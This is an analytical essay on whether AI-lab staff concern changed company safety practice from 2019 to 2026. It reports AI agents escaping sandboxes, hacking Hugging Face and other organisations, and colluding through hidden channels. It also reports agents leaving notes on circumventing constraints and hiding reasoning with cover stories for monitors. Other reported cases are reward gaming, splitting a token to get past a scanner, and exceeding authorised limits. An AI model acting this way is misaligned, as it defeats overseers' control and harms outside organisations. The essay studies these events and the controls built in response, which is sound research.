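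The new safeguards included:

- separate AI models that screened conversations as they happened, at first only for help with biological weapons
- rewards for outsiders who found ways round these filters
- limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model
- a rule that a second person had to approve any employee's access to the model itself

The last two were among more than 100 new security controls. The filters needed extra computing power and would sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

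### Did a written threshold do the work of staff alarm?

For weapons risks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had mostly settled the company's response before anyone tested Claude Opus 4. It set out which findings mattered, what the company would do about them and who would decide. One team tested the model and wrote a report, a second team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Worried testers didn't have to convince colleagues that disaster was likely. They could point to the policy's threshold, and doubt about whether the model was below it was enough to require stronger safeguards.

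Staff judgement also played a part. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put the new protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not that model proved to need them. Staff had noticed that Sonnet 3.7 was somewhat better at tasks related to biological weapons, and they expected the next model to come near the threshold. They knew from the rule which change to look for, and their judgement about the trend gave the company time to prepare.

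People who had been alarmed by a model also wrote the rule. Three of those who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. They had no set procedure for dealing with a worrying model in 2019, but they had one by 2025.

The threshold did not apply to blackmail, because the policy covered dangerous capabilities and set no limit on how often a model might threaten an engineer. Anthropic had to rely on its own judgement, and nothing obliged it to take Apollo's advice. Publishing the results at least let outsiders examine that judgement. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that leading models from other companies also often resorted to blackmail in similar tests, which suggests that the problem was not unique to Claude. Releasing the results probably embarrassed Anthropic somewhat, but did it much less harm than delaying the model would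 have.

A company can also change its own rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, written around the time of the launch, criticised the company for loosening its promises. In the version of the policy in force, Level 3 did not require protection against theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who already had access to the systems running the model or could ask for it.

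### How do the four cases compare?

| | Speed | Could others check the evidence? | Cost of acting on the alarm | Rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Withheld from the start, published in full after nine months | They could read samples but not test the full model | Low | Only a general expectation, in OpenAI's charter, of publishing less |
| LaMDA | Many months of discussion, then dismissal about a month after leave began | They could read what it wrote, but this could not settle the question | High, if Google had needed a chatbot's consent | Review under Google's AI Principles, and rules on secrecy |
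| Altman | About a year of preparation, reversed in five days | Staff had not seen the board's document | Possibly the whole company | Power to remove him, but no rule on when |
| Claude Opus 4 | Preparation began after the previous model's launch | Anthropic published detailed results | Moderate, and the launch went ahead | A threshold for weapons, none for blackmail |

The burden of taking precautions seems to explain what companies did better than the quality of the evidence does. OpenAI and Anthropic took precautions when the burden was manageable. The blackmail result was the best-documented finding, and it led to publication but, as far as outsiders can tell, no delay. This fits the research on how managers respond to suggestions.

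Acting quickly was not a sign of success either. OpenAI's board moved faster than anyone else once it had decided, but nobody had prepared the staff, and the decision lasted less than a week. Anthropic started before it needed to, so it had more time.

These influences overlap, so four cases are too few to separate them. In the GPT-2 case, the precaution required little sacrifice and the worried people were already in charge. In the Claude Opus 4 case, a rule existed, but following it did not stop the launch. A better test of written rules would be a case where one required a company to give up something valuable, such as a finished model its customers were waiting for.

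## What did staff see in 2026, and did their views change?

What AI models did in 2026 is much better documented publicly than what staff thought about it. Investigators published long reports on the worst incident, but the evidence of staff opinion comes mostly from one open letter and anonymous comments to reporters.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had removed their usual guardrails and put them in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to have no internet access. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, one model was the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. Without being told to, agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They also hacked other companies,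 and OpenAI didn't realise for several days.

Fortune (2026) dated the break-in to 9 July, Hugging Face's announcement to 16 July and OpenAI's admission to 21 July. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

OpenAI executives told a session in Las Vegas that the trouble went back to 7 May, when researchers gave an unreleased model tasks that should have been impossible inside the test environment. The model launched several copies of itself, which began leaving messages for one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quoted a Reuters report in which unnamed people described notes found inside OpenAI's systems. In these notes, an agent had apparently explained to future versions of itself how to get round the company's constraints.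 OpenAI later concluded that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some staff may therefore have seen alarming behaviour weeks before the public learned of it, but no published account shows how many, or what they said about it.

On 26 August METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an investigation of the incident. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts had said. Staff already knew that models cheat on tests, so they were probably more shocked that hundreds of agents had cooperated through an unapproved channel.

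The damage seems to have been limited, and people disagreed about what that meant. Astral Codex Ten criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for being reassured by it, and compared this to feeling safe because the first bomb at Pearl Harbor hit an empty part of a ship. In Dillon's terms, Cowen treated the event as a resilient near miss, while Astral Codex Ten treated it as a vulnerable one. Staff presumably divided in the same way, but nobody has published a count.

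### The breaches that Anthropic found later

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever escaped unnoticed. The Center for AI Safety reported that, starting in April, several Claude models had left supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations. One of these models also planted harmful code in a software repository and made an unauthorised attempt to get hold of money. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

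Anthropic did not know about these breaches for about three months, so they could not have changed anyone's mind during that time. The quiet among its staff that spring is therefore poor evidence that they had seen the same things as OpenAI's staff and reacted more calmly.

Both companies also described smaller incidents, closer to what staff might meet in ordinary work. According to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026), the long-task model that OpenAI described in July was supposed to share its results on Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment and then posted a public request on GitHub, where programmers share code. In October Anthropic reported that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real online forms and found ways round limits on what they could access. It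 said these incidents had little impact and involved no customer data, but that a model could overstep an instruction even when each step looked harmless.

### Models that hide their reasoning

Researchers often make a model write out its reasoning before it acts, so that people or other software can look for signs of cheating. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that this check was failing. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models showed less of their reasoning, sometimes hid it entirely, and sometimes wrote a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them.

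These claims are less certain than the break-ins, because they come from unnamed people and no company has published matching figures. Writing less is also less serious than giving a false explanation, since a stronger model might just need fewer written steps, while a false explanation is deception, whatever produced it. If the sources are right about the false explanations, staff have good reason to worry more about them than about an escape. A company can repair a sandbox, but if it can't trust a model's account of what it is doing, it has less reason to trust the model's good behaviour in any test.

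### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

In the statement, published on 28 July, the signers wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". thezvi reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it did not call for a change of pace now.

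Signers of the same text disagreed about much else. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said that he and most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Another signer, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. A third, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

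Work on the statement probably began before OpenAI admitted to the break-in, though no published account seems to give a date for the drafting. The statement came out a week after the admission. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. If work had begun only after the admission, they would have had seven days to agree a text, approach staff at rival companies and collect more than 1,100 signatures. The text mentions no incident, and its subject is automated research, which Anthropic had written about in June. But even if the drafting came first, many people may have signed after hearing about the Hugging Face incident.

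### Who signed, and how many did not?

The open letter had 1,134 signers on its first day, according to both SiliconANGLE (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and a copy that akrolsmir made that evening. The total rose to 1,224 the next day (thezvi's post), 1,273 on 30 July (Le360, *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development*, 2026), 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026) and 1,386 by late November (Infobae, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean*, 2026).

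About 82 per cent of the letter's final signatories had signed by the end of the first day, and only 62 people joined between 2 August and late November. METR's findings, Anthropic's October report and further trouble at OpenAI all came in that period. The small number of later signatures may mean that these events did not frighten many more people. It could also be because open letters usually attract signatures while they are in the news, or because newly worried employees wanted something stronger than a request for tools.

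thezvi also reproduced an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July. Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn and counted signers by searching the statement's web page:

| | Share who signed | Signers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figures are rough. Trask found 13 more Anthropic signers than akrolsmir did, perhaps only because they counted at different times of day. The signers listed under Google include people outside DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google's cloud business, so DeepMind's true share is lower. Across the three companies, about 4 per cent had signed. Nobody knows how many of the rest disagreed, never saw the statement or feared the consequences of signing it.

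Staff seem to have been less afraid to sign publicly in July than in February, when staff at Google and OpenAI protested over military AI. Engadget reported that about half of the signers of the February letter were anonymous at first. In July the share was 24 per cent, and the senior signers probably help to explain why. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief executive of Inherent, a smaller company, as well as chief scientists at OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the request the day it came out. Meta declined to comment, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and Google did not respond in time. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were not among the named signers.

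The endorsements made signing safer, so a signature is weaker evidence of strong feeling. At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, employees who signed were agreeing with their company. Astral Codex Ten noted that Amodei's name appeared only after the statement was public, perhaps because he did not want to pressure his staff. The same post gave about a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the statement all along. Even if they were, more than a thousand people chose to sign, and most of their colleagues did not.

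### What the comments show

Seventy signers, about 6 per cent of those who signed on the first day, left a public comment. Only one of them, Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, mentioned the break-in, calling it an "undeniable warning sign". Most of the others wrote about competition, the speed of progress or the need for governments to cooperate.

Matthew Rahtz and Stephanie Chan of Google and Max Kaufmann of Anthropic said that progress had been faster than they had expected. Kaufmann wrote that things were moving much faster than he had thought even a year earlier, and that the pace scared him. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, said that a year before he had written his own code and asked Claude for help, but now he gave Claude high-level instructions and wrote none. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that colleagues were debating whether AI would advance itself past human control in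 two years or in four.

Only one signer in 70 mentioned Hugging Face, but others may also have cared about it. Some comments may have predated the news. OpenAI employees also had reasons not to criticise their own company's security on a public page, and the person who did mention the incident works for a competitor. Vie McCoy of OpenAI was slightly more direct on social media, writing that recent events had shown that "we need to dedicate more resources than we thought to alignment". This is one of the few public statements in which an employee of the company responsible links a change of view to those events. McCoy added that this was not a call to stop.

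### What insiders told Axios in November

Mills's report of 24 November is the strongest evidence that alarm had spread beyond the people who sign letters. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests the models had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely.

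The sources also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Mills cited an Anthropic mathematician who had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model that had helped prove hundreds of other results. She did not claim that any model had surpassed humans in every field.

Her sources agreed that researchers had not yet found a technical way to control the most advanced models, but disagreed on whether they would. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A middle proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and let customers use them only through limited products, for example in science or mathematics. That would not remove the danger, because researchers warned that internal testing and use carry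 risks too, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing and involved a model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release.

Employees who understood the possible consequences of releasing the models also told Mills they feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson cited the delay to one model's pretraining, and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that staff were worried. Infobae noted that neither company had announced it would stop releasing its models.

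The report lacks the details needed to measure a change in opinion. Mills did not say how many of her sources were current employees, how many came from each of the two companies, or what they had thought a year earlier. "Many employees" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, which may be wrong, as such impressions often are in groups where most people keep their views private.

The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at AI companies started to shift in June, and he attributed this to more persistent models and the results of internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* described his account as personal experience that nobody had independently verified. If Curran is right, the shift began before the public heard of any break-in, so staff were reacting to what they saw at work or to the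 general pace of progress.

### Were the signers worried already?

Many signatories were clearly worried about AI before the break-in. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote of choosing a career in AI safety because AI could go very badly, and The Decoder noted how well represented safety researchers were. The signing rates also suggest this. If the break-in had been the main reason to sign, OpenAI's employees, who were closest to it, should have signed at a higher rate than Anthropic's, but they signed at about a third of the rate. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, and its senior staff signed in large numbers, which explains the gap better than anything that happened in July.

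The best reply is that someone who was already worried can become more worried, or start to want something different. Kaufmann's comment is an example. The people whose views changed most may also be missing from the list of signatories. Someone who had dismissed the idea that a model would escape learned much more when one did than a colleague who had long expected it, but would probably need more than a week to come round to signing a public statement. Altman, who said the break-in affected him "viscerally", did not sign either. Astral Codex Ten was puzzled by his reaction, since Altman had read the literature that predicted such events. But people can know an argument without feeling its force, as the plank experiments suggested.

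### Who talks to reporters?

Frightened or angry employees have more reason to contact a journalist than contented ones. If one employee in ten is alarmed, and alarmed employees are ten times as likely as their colleagues to talk, 53 per cent of those who talk will be alarmed. If half of all employees are alarmed, the share rises to 91 per cent. A reporter could hear mostly from alarmed people in either case, and would have trouble telling whether a tenth or half of the staff were alarmed. The people Mills spoke to amount to less than 1 per cent of the roughly 16,000 employees that LinkedIn showed at the two companies in July.

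But selection can also hide alarm, because staff who talk to the press risk their jobs and shares, and those who know an unreleased model in most detail are the easiest for an employer to identify. Mills's sources also disagreed about what to do, so they are less likely to have been a single faction with a prepared message. The number of sources is stronger evidence that there is a serious internal debate than that one side is winning it.

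### Does the alarm serve as marketing?

When a company warns that its product is dangerously powerful, it also advertises the product's power. One anonymous signer from Meta thought that people had exaggerated the security abilities of frontier models, and people had already made accusations of hype over GPT-2. Jensen Huang dismissed the fears as a distraction after the November report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. He also has an interest in the matter, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use.

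Marketing is a poor explanation for the break-in itself. Hugging Face found the intruder and went to the authorities before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Astral Codex Ten argued that a company would not invent an incident that made it pause its own training, though it allowed that the pause might turn out to have had other causes. Marketing explains the November report even less well, because the sources accused their own executives, and staff with shares had little to gain from such a story. Anthropic had recently gone public, and on the day Mills published, its shares fell below the offer price for the first time in premarket trading, although nothing shows that her report was the reason.

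Marketing may still have affected how companies described these events, since companies have an incentive to stress how clever the agents were and say less about how badly the sandbox worked.

### Incidents or progress?

The last objection is the strongest because most of the evidence supports it. The signers wrote about automated research, the commenters about speed, and Curran about capability. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now rather wished it were harder. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many signers probably acted out of "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

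The two causes are hard to separate, because a weaker model could not have broken into Hugging Face. The incident may have mattered more for showing what developers fail to notice than for showing what their models can do. OpenAI's staff already knew from test scores that their models were good at hacking, but in July they learned that hundreds of agents could work together for days without the company realising. McCoy and Smith both seem to have drawn this lesson, but they are only two people.

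Better sandboxes and monitoring should calm staff if they are alarmed mainly by incidents, but if AI progress alarms them, they could become more frightened even in a year without any sandbox escapes.

### A survey that could settle it

There appears to be no public survey of the same AI company staff before and after an incident. The nearest substitutes are the July letter, whose signers wanted the option of slowing down, and the November report, in which some sources wanted to stop. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so comparing them can't show that anyone's views changed.

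A better study would start before the next incident. An outside research body would draw a random sample of staff at several companies, from every kind of job, and ask the same people the same questions every four weeks:

- How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that one of your company's models will cause serious harm outside the company within a year?
- How worried are you about this, from 0 to 10?
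- If the decision were yours, would you delay the next release by three months, even if rivals carried on?
- Whom have you told about a concern in the past month, and what happened?
- Which incidents have you heard about, and did you learn of them at work or from the news?

The first two questions separate people's estimates from their feelings, which Dillon and Tinsley found can change independently. The third is about a decision the company could make, and the fourth is about what staff did.

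Surveying a random quarter of the sample each week would let the researchers separate the effect of an incident from that of AI progress, because capability usually builds up over months, while news of an incident arrives on a particular day. Suppose average worry had risen by 0.1 points a week to 5.7, and then stood at 6.6 in the week after a break-in became known. The trend alone would have brought it to 5.8, so the incident probably added the other 0.8. Later surveys would show whether the effect lasted. The researchers would also need the dates on which staff first used each new model, since a sudden improvement in capability could cause a similar jump.

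If answers on the worry scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, 250 answers a week would detect a jump of about 0.6 points four times out of five. That would take 1,000 people at a company, or fewer if the researchers used each person's earlier answers to reduce the noise. A company could learn more by giving a random half of the sample its full incident report a week before the other half. The difference between the two halves' answers would show what the details added to the effect of the headlines.

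The researchers would have to keep questioning people who left. Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and David Robinson of OpenAI both signed in July and later resigned, and in a survey of current staff their departures would have looked like a fall in concern. The researchers would also have to convince staff that managers could never see individual answers, which probably means keeping names outside the company and publishing no results for small teams. Even then, employees who knew that the results might influence a release could exaggerate their worry to delay it, or hide it to protect the value of their shares. Publishing each round only after a long delay would reduce the temptation to do either, but would make the survey less useful as a warning.

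## Did company practice change in 2026, and did staff cause it?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed work several times in 2026, and both later released stronger models. Staff findings probably caused some of the less publicised changes. The pauses that made the news mostly followed break-ins at other organisations, and would probably have happened without employee complaints.

The companies described most of these changes themselves, mainly in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These accounts are good evidence of what a company did but weaker evidence of why, because a company looks better if it chose to pause than if it gave in to pressure. The table lists the main steps towards caution up to early December.

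| 2026 | Company | Change | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Undid three days of training on a model that was gaming its rewards | Resumed from an earlier version |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments | Ended after about a month |
| April | Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Most teams finished by early summer |
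| By early summer | OpenAI | Paused internal use of a long-running model | Restored limited access |
| July | OpenAI | Stopped its best models from running code or using internet tools in research | Resumed case by case |
| By 18 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run | Restarted both, the largest run on 28 August |
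| August | Anthropic | Halted outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking ability and, briefly, its own | Resumed under new rules |
| August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| By mid-September | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Unclear |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
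| Late September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| 29 September | Google, Meta and four others | Signed a White House safety accord | Voluntary |
| November | OpenAI | Announced a central stop system and described new safety requirements | In use |
| 22 November | OpenAI | Its chief scientist proposed common limits on training | No limit agreed |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining and a pause in general release of new frontier models | Still in place in early December |

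Staff caused a change if it probably would not have happened without something they reported or argued for. This test is stricter than saying they cause every change because they carry out everything a company does. If the change would have come later or in a weaker form without them, they sped it up or strengthened it. If an accident, a government or a rival would have produced it anyway, they only welcomed it.

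### Problems that staff found first

The clearest case of staff changing company practice is a small one. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a version of the model saved before these habits appeared and changed the tasks that had caused them. Outsiders didn't know about the problem, so no customer, rival or government can have pressed for the fix.

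In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning. Staff were building environments faster than they could check them. They had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. During the freeze, they flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs.

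The freeze probably made a difference. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. Real training would mix flawed environments with sound ones, so the experiment exaggerates what would have happened without the freeze. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

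In early April, Anthropic's security team started a much larger change, a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences. This took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Some researchers left model training to join the 150 product engineers on security work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet fixed criteria before it could return to its usual work.

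According to Anthropic's dates, these moves began in April and the company didn't learn of its models' break-ins until July, so the moves weren't a response to the summer's incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) makes them look like one by reporting them together with the pauses that followed those incidents. The security team was reacting to Mythos, which well-resourced attackers might try to steal, and to the growing number of agents working inside the company.

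Staff probably caused this change, though they were specialists with authority over security, which most worried employees lack. Anthropic credits its security team, and nobody outside the company seems to have asked it to stop work on products. Government attention may have helped. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and according to Axios, this pushed the Trump administration into the role of gatekeeper.

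OpenAI's pause in internal use of its long-running model also began with behaviour people saw at work. In one case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and a scanner blocked its command because it contained a password-like token. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together when the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

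After pausing access, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can halt it. When staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. The rating may be fair if the machine held nothing important. But if OpenAI gave that rating because the command timed out, it made the same mistake as Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who judged lucky decisions by how they ended.

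Staff findings probably caused this pause too. OpenAI had restored access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July, so the pause came before the public knew of any break-in. The pause also caused little disruption, since only a limited group was using the model.

### Pauses that followed harm to outsiders

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in within days. It stopped its best models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters, let them run code again under restrictions fairly quickly, and then reviewed each kind of work separately. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to attack their own defences and extend monitoring. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

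OpenAI gave the break-in as one of its two main reasons for slowing down. The other was evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acted on this evidence from 7 August. The evidence must have come from staff, but the break-in alone would probably have forced some kind of pause, so staff probably sped up or broadened the changes.

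*Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence that staff changed company practice. The statement came out three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, which did not mention it. According to Axios, Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, so it is hard to treat it as staff pressure on OpenAI's management.

Former OpenAI insiders pressed the company to explain itself. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works for a rival, had asked for a detailed transcript. OpenAI promised a technical report the same day, 24 July, and published it a month later. It might have done so anyway, but their demands made it more embarrassing to stay silent.

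Anthropic's August changes had a similar cause, because it discovered its own breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure. A rival's accident made it more careful, as happened with airlines. Anthropic found that it had relied mainly on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that detects escape attempts, blocks them before they run and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it had no access. Being told falsely that it had no access may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

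Staff worry doesn't explain these changes well, because the people testing Claude had not expected the problem. Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its August post mentioned that many employees had signed the letter, but discussed this under cooperation between companies, separately from its own decisions. Most staff presumably welcomed the pauses, and some designed the new safeguards.

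### Did OpenAI stop sooner the second time?

On 20 September a research model in training at OpenAI used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that OpenAI resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

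OpenAI took days to notice the break-in in July. In September, its monitoring caught a model that had contacted an outside chatbot. The September incident was much smaller, but the company stopped work for nearly as long as it had in July, which is evidence that it had become more careful rather than used to such incidents. Two incidents in three months are too few to show whether this will last.

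A monitoring model, not an employee, caught the September incident. It watches the training of OpenAI's most advanced systems and can request a stop through a system called Control Room. Control Room gives every research job an identifier, and the software running the model must get permission before producing more output. If someone has stopped the job, the request fails. Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop because the software stores permissions briefly. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request.

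Staff still decide some of the hardest questions, such as when training may restart. Any job in which a model works as an agent also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI admits that safety cases slow its releases. A safety case may give a worried researcher something to challenge before a job begins, if the people approving it will listen.

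### Who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), said this was because the model had not reliably stayed within what testers authorised it to do. OpenAI gave a blander explanation in a document of 18 November, saying the delay would give it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

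The two explanations are compatible, and together they make this the best public example of staff findings stopping a release. Nobody has linked GPT-6.1 Astra to any harm outside the company. Competition should have pushed OpenAI towards release, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The testers' position may also have been strengthened by a rule OpenAI had applied since August, which required better evidence that a model behaves as intended. When Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 2025, Anthropic had no rule that the result could violate.

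But the testers may have only reported that the model fell short, with managers then postponing it as a matter of routine. Or the testers may have urged a delay that executives at first resisted, which would be much better evidence that alarmed employees can change a company's decisions. It isn't clear from the published accounts which happened.

The company also faced other pressures. News of the decision broke on 28 September, while training was still paused because of the DNS incident, and a day before OpenAI signed the White House accord. Executives had just seen one model exceed its limits and may have been more ready than usual to believe that another would. Business customers who give an agent access to their files will not want one that ignores their instructions, so the safer decision may also have protected the product.

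OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have appeared. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a repaired version or a separate model. Either way, OpenAI delayed a release by weeks and did not give up a generation of models. The testers' findings probably caused the delay, and the September incident probably made it easier to approve.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

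*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph in which Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had yet reached. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

Anthropic is using the time to move staff and improve security. Dozens of engineers who worked on making models more capable have already joined safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

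Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were 13 weeks, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay looks smaller compared with how fast Anthropic was improving its models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even with a six-week pause, the company would make as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 92 weeks.

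The decision came before the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. Its author objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic will decide for itself when it is ready, but still believed the company had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This is a reasonable view of the evidence.

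Mills's report can't have prompted the delay, because Anthropic had decided on it at least four weeks earlier, although its spokesperson mentioned the delay when she asked about employees' fears in November. Investors probably didn't demand it either, because the prospectus listed slower progress as a risk to them. They didn't punish the company for it. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, though part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

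No published document credits staff with the delay, but they could still have influenced it because companies compete for researchers. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that depends on safety-minded researchers has a reason to satisfy them before they complain. Staff probably made the delay happen sooner, though this is an inference from the company's incentives.

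Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and began waiting 14 days before using each newly trained model in research on its successors. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. Amodei called the waiting period an experiment. He wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

### Google and Meta

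Google and Meta have published less about any pauses. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down, so an executive can delay a particular model without supporting a general slowdown. His statement doesn't show whether staff asked for the delay.

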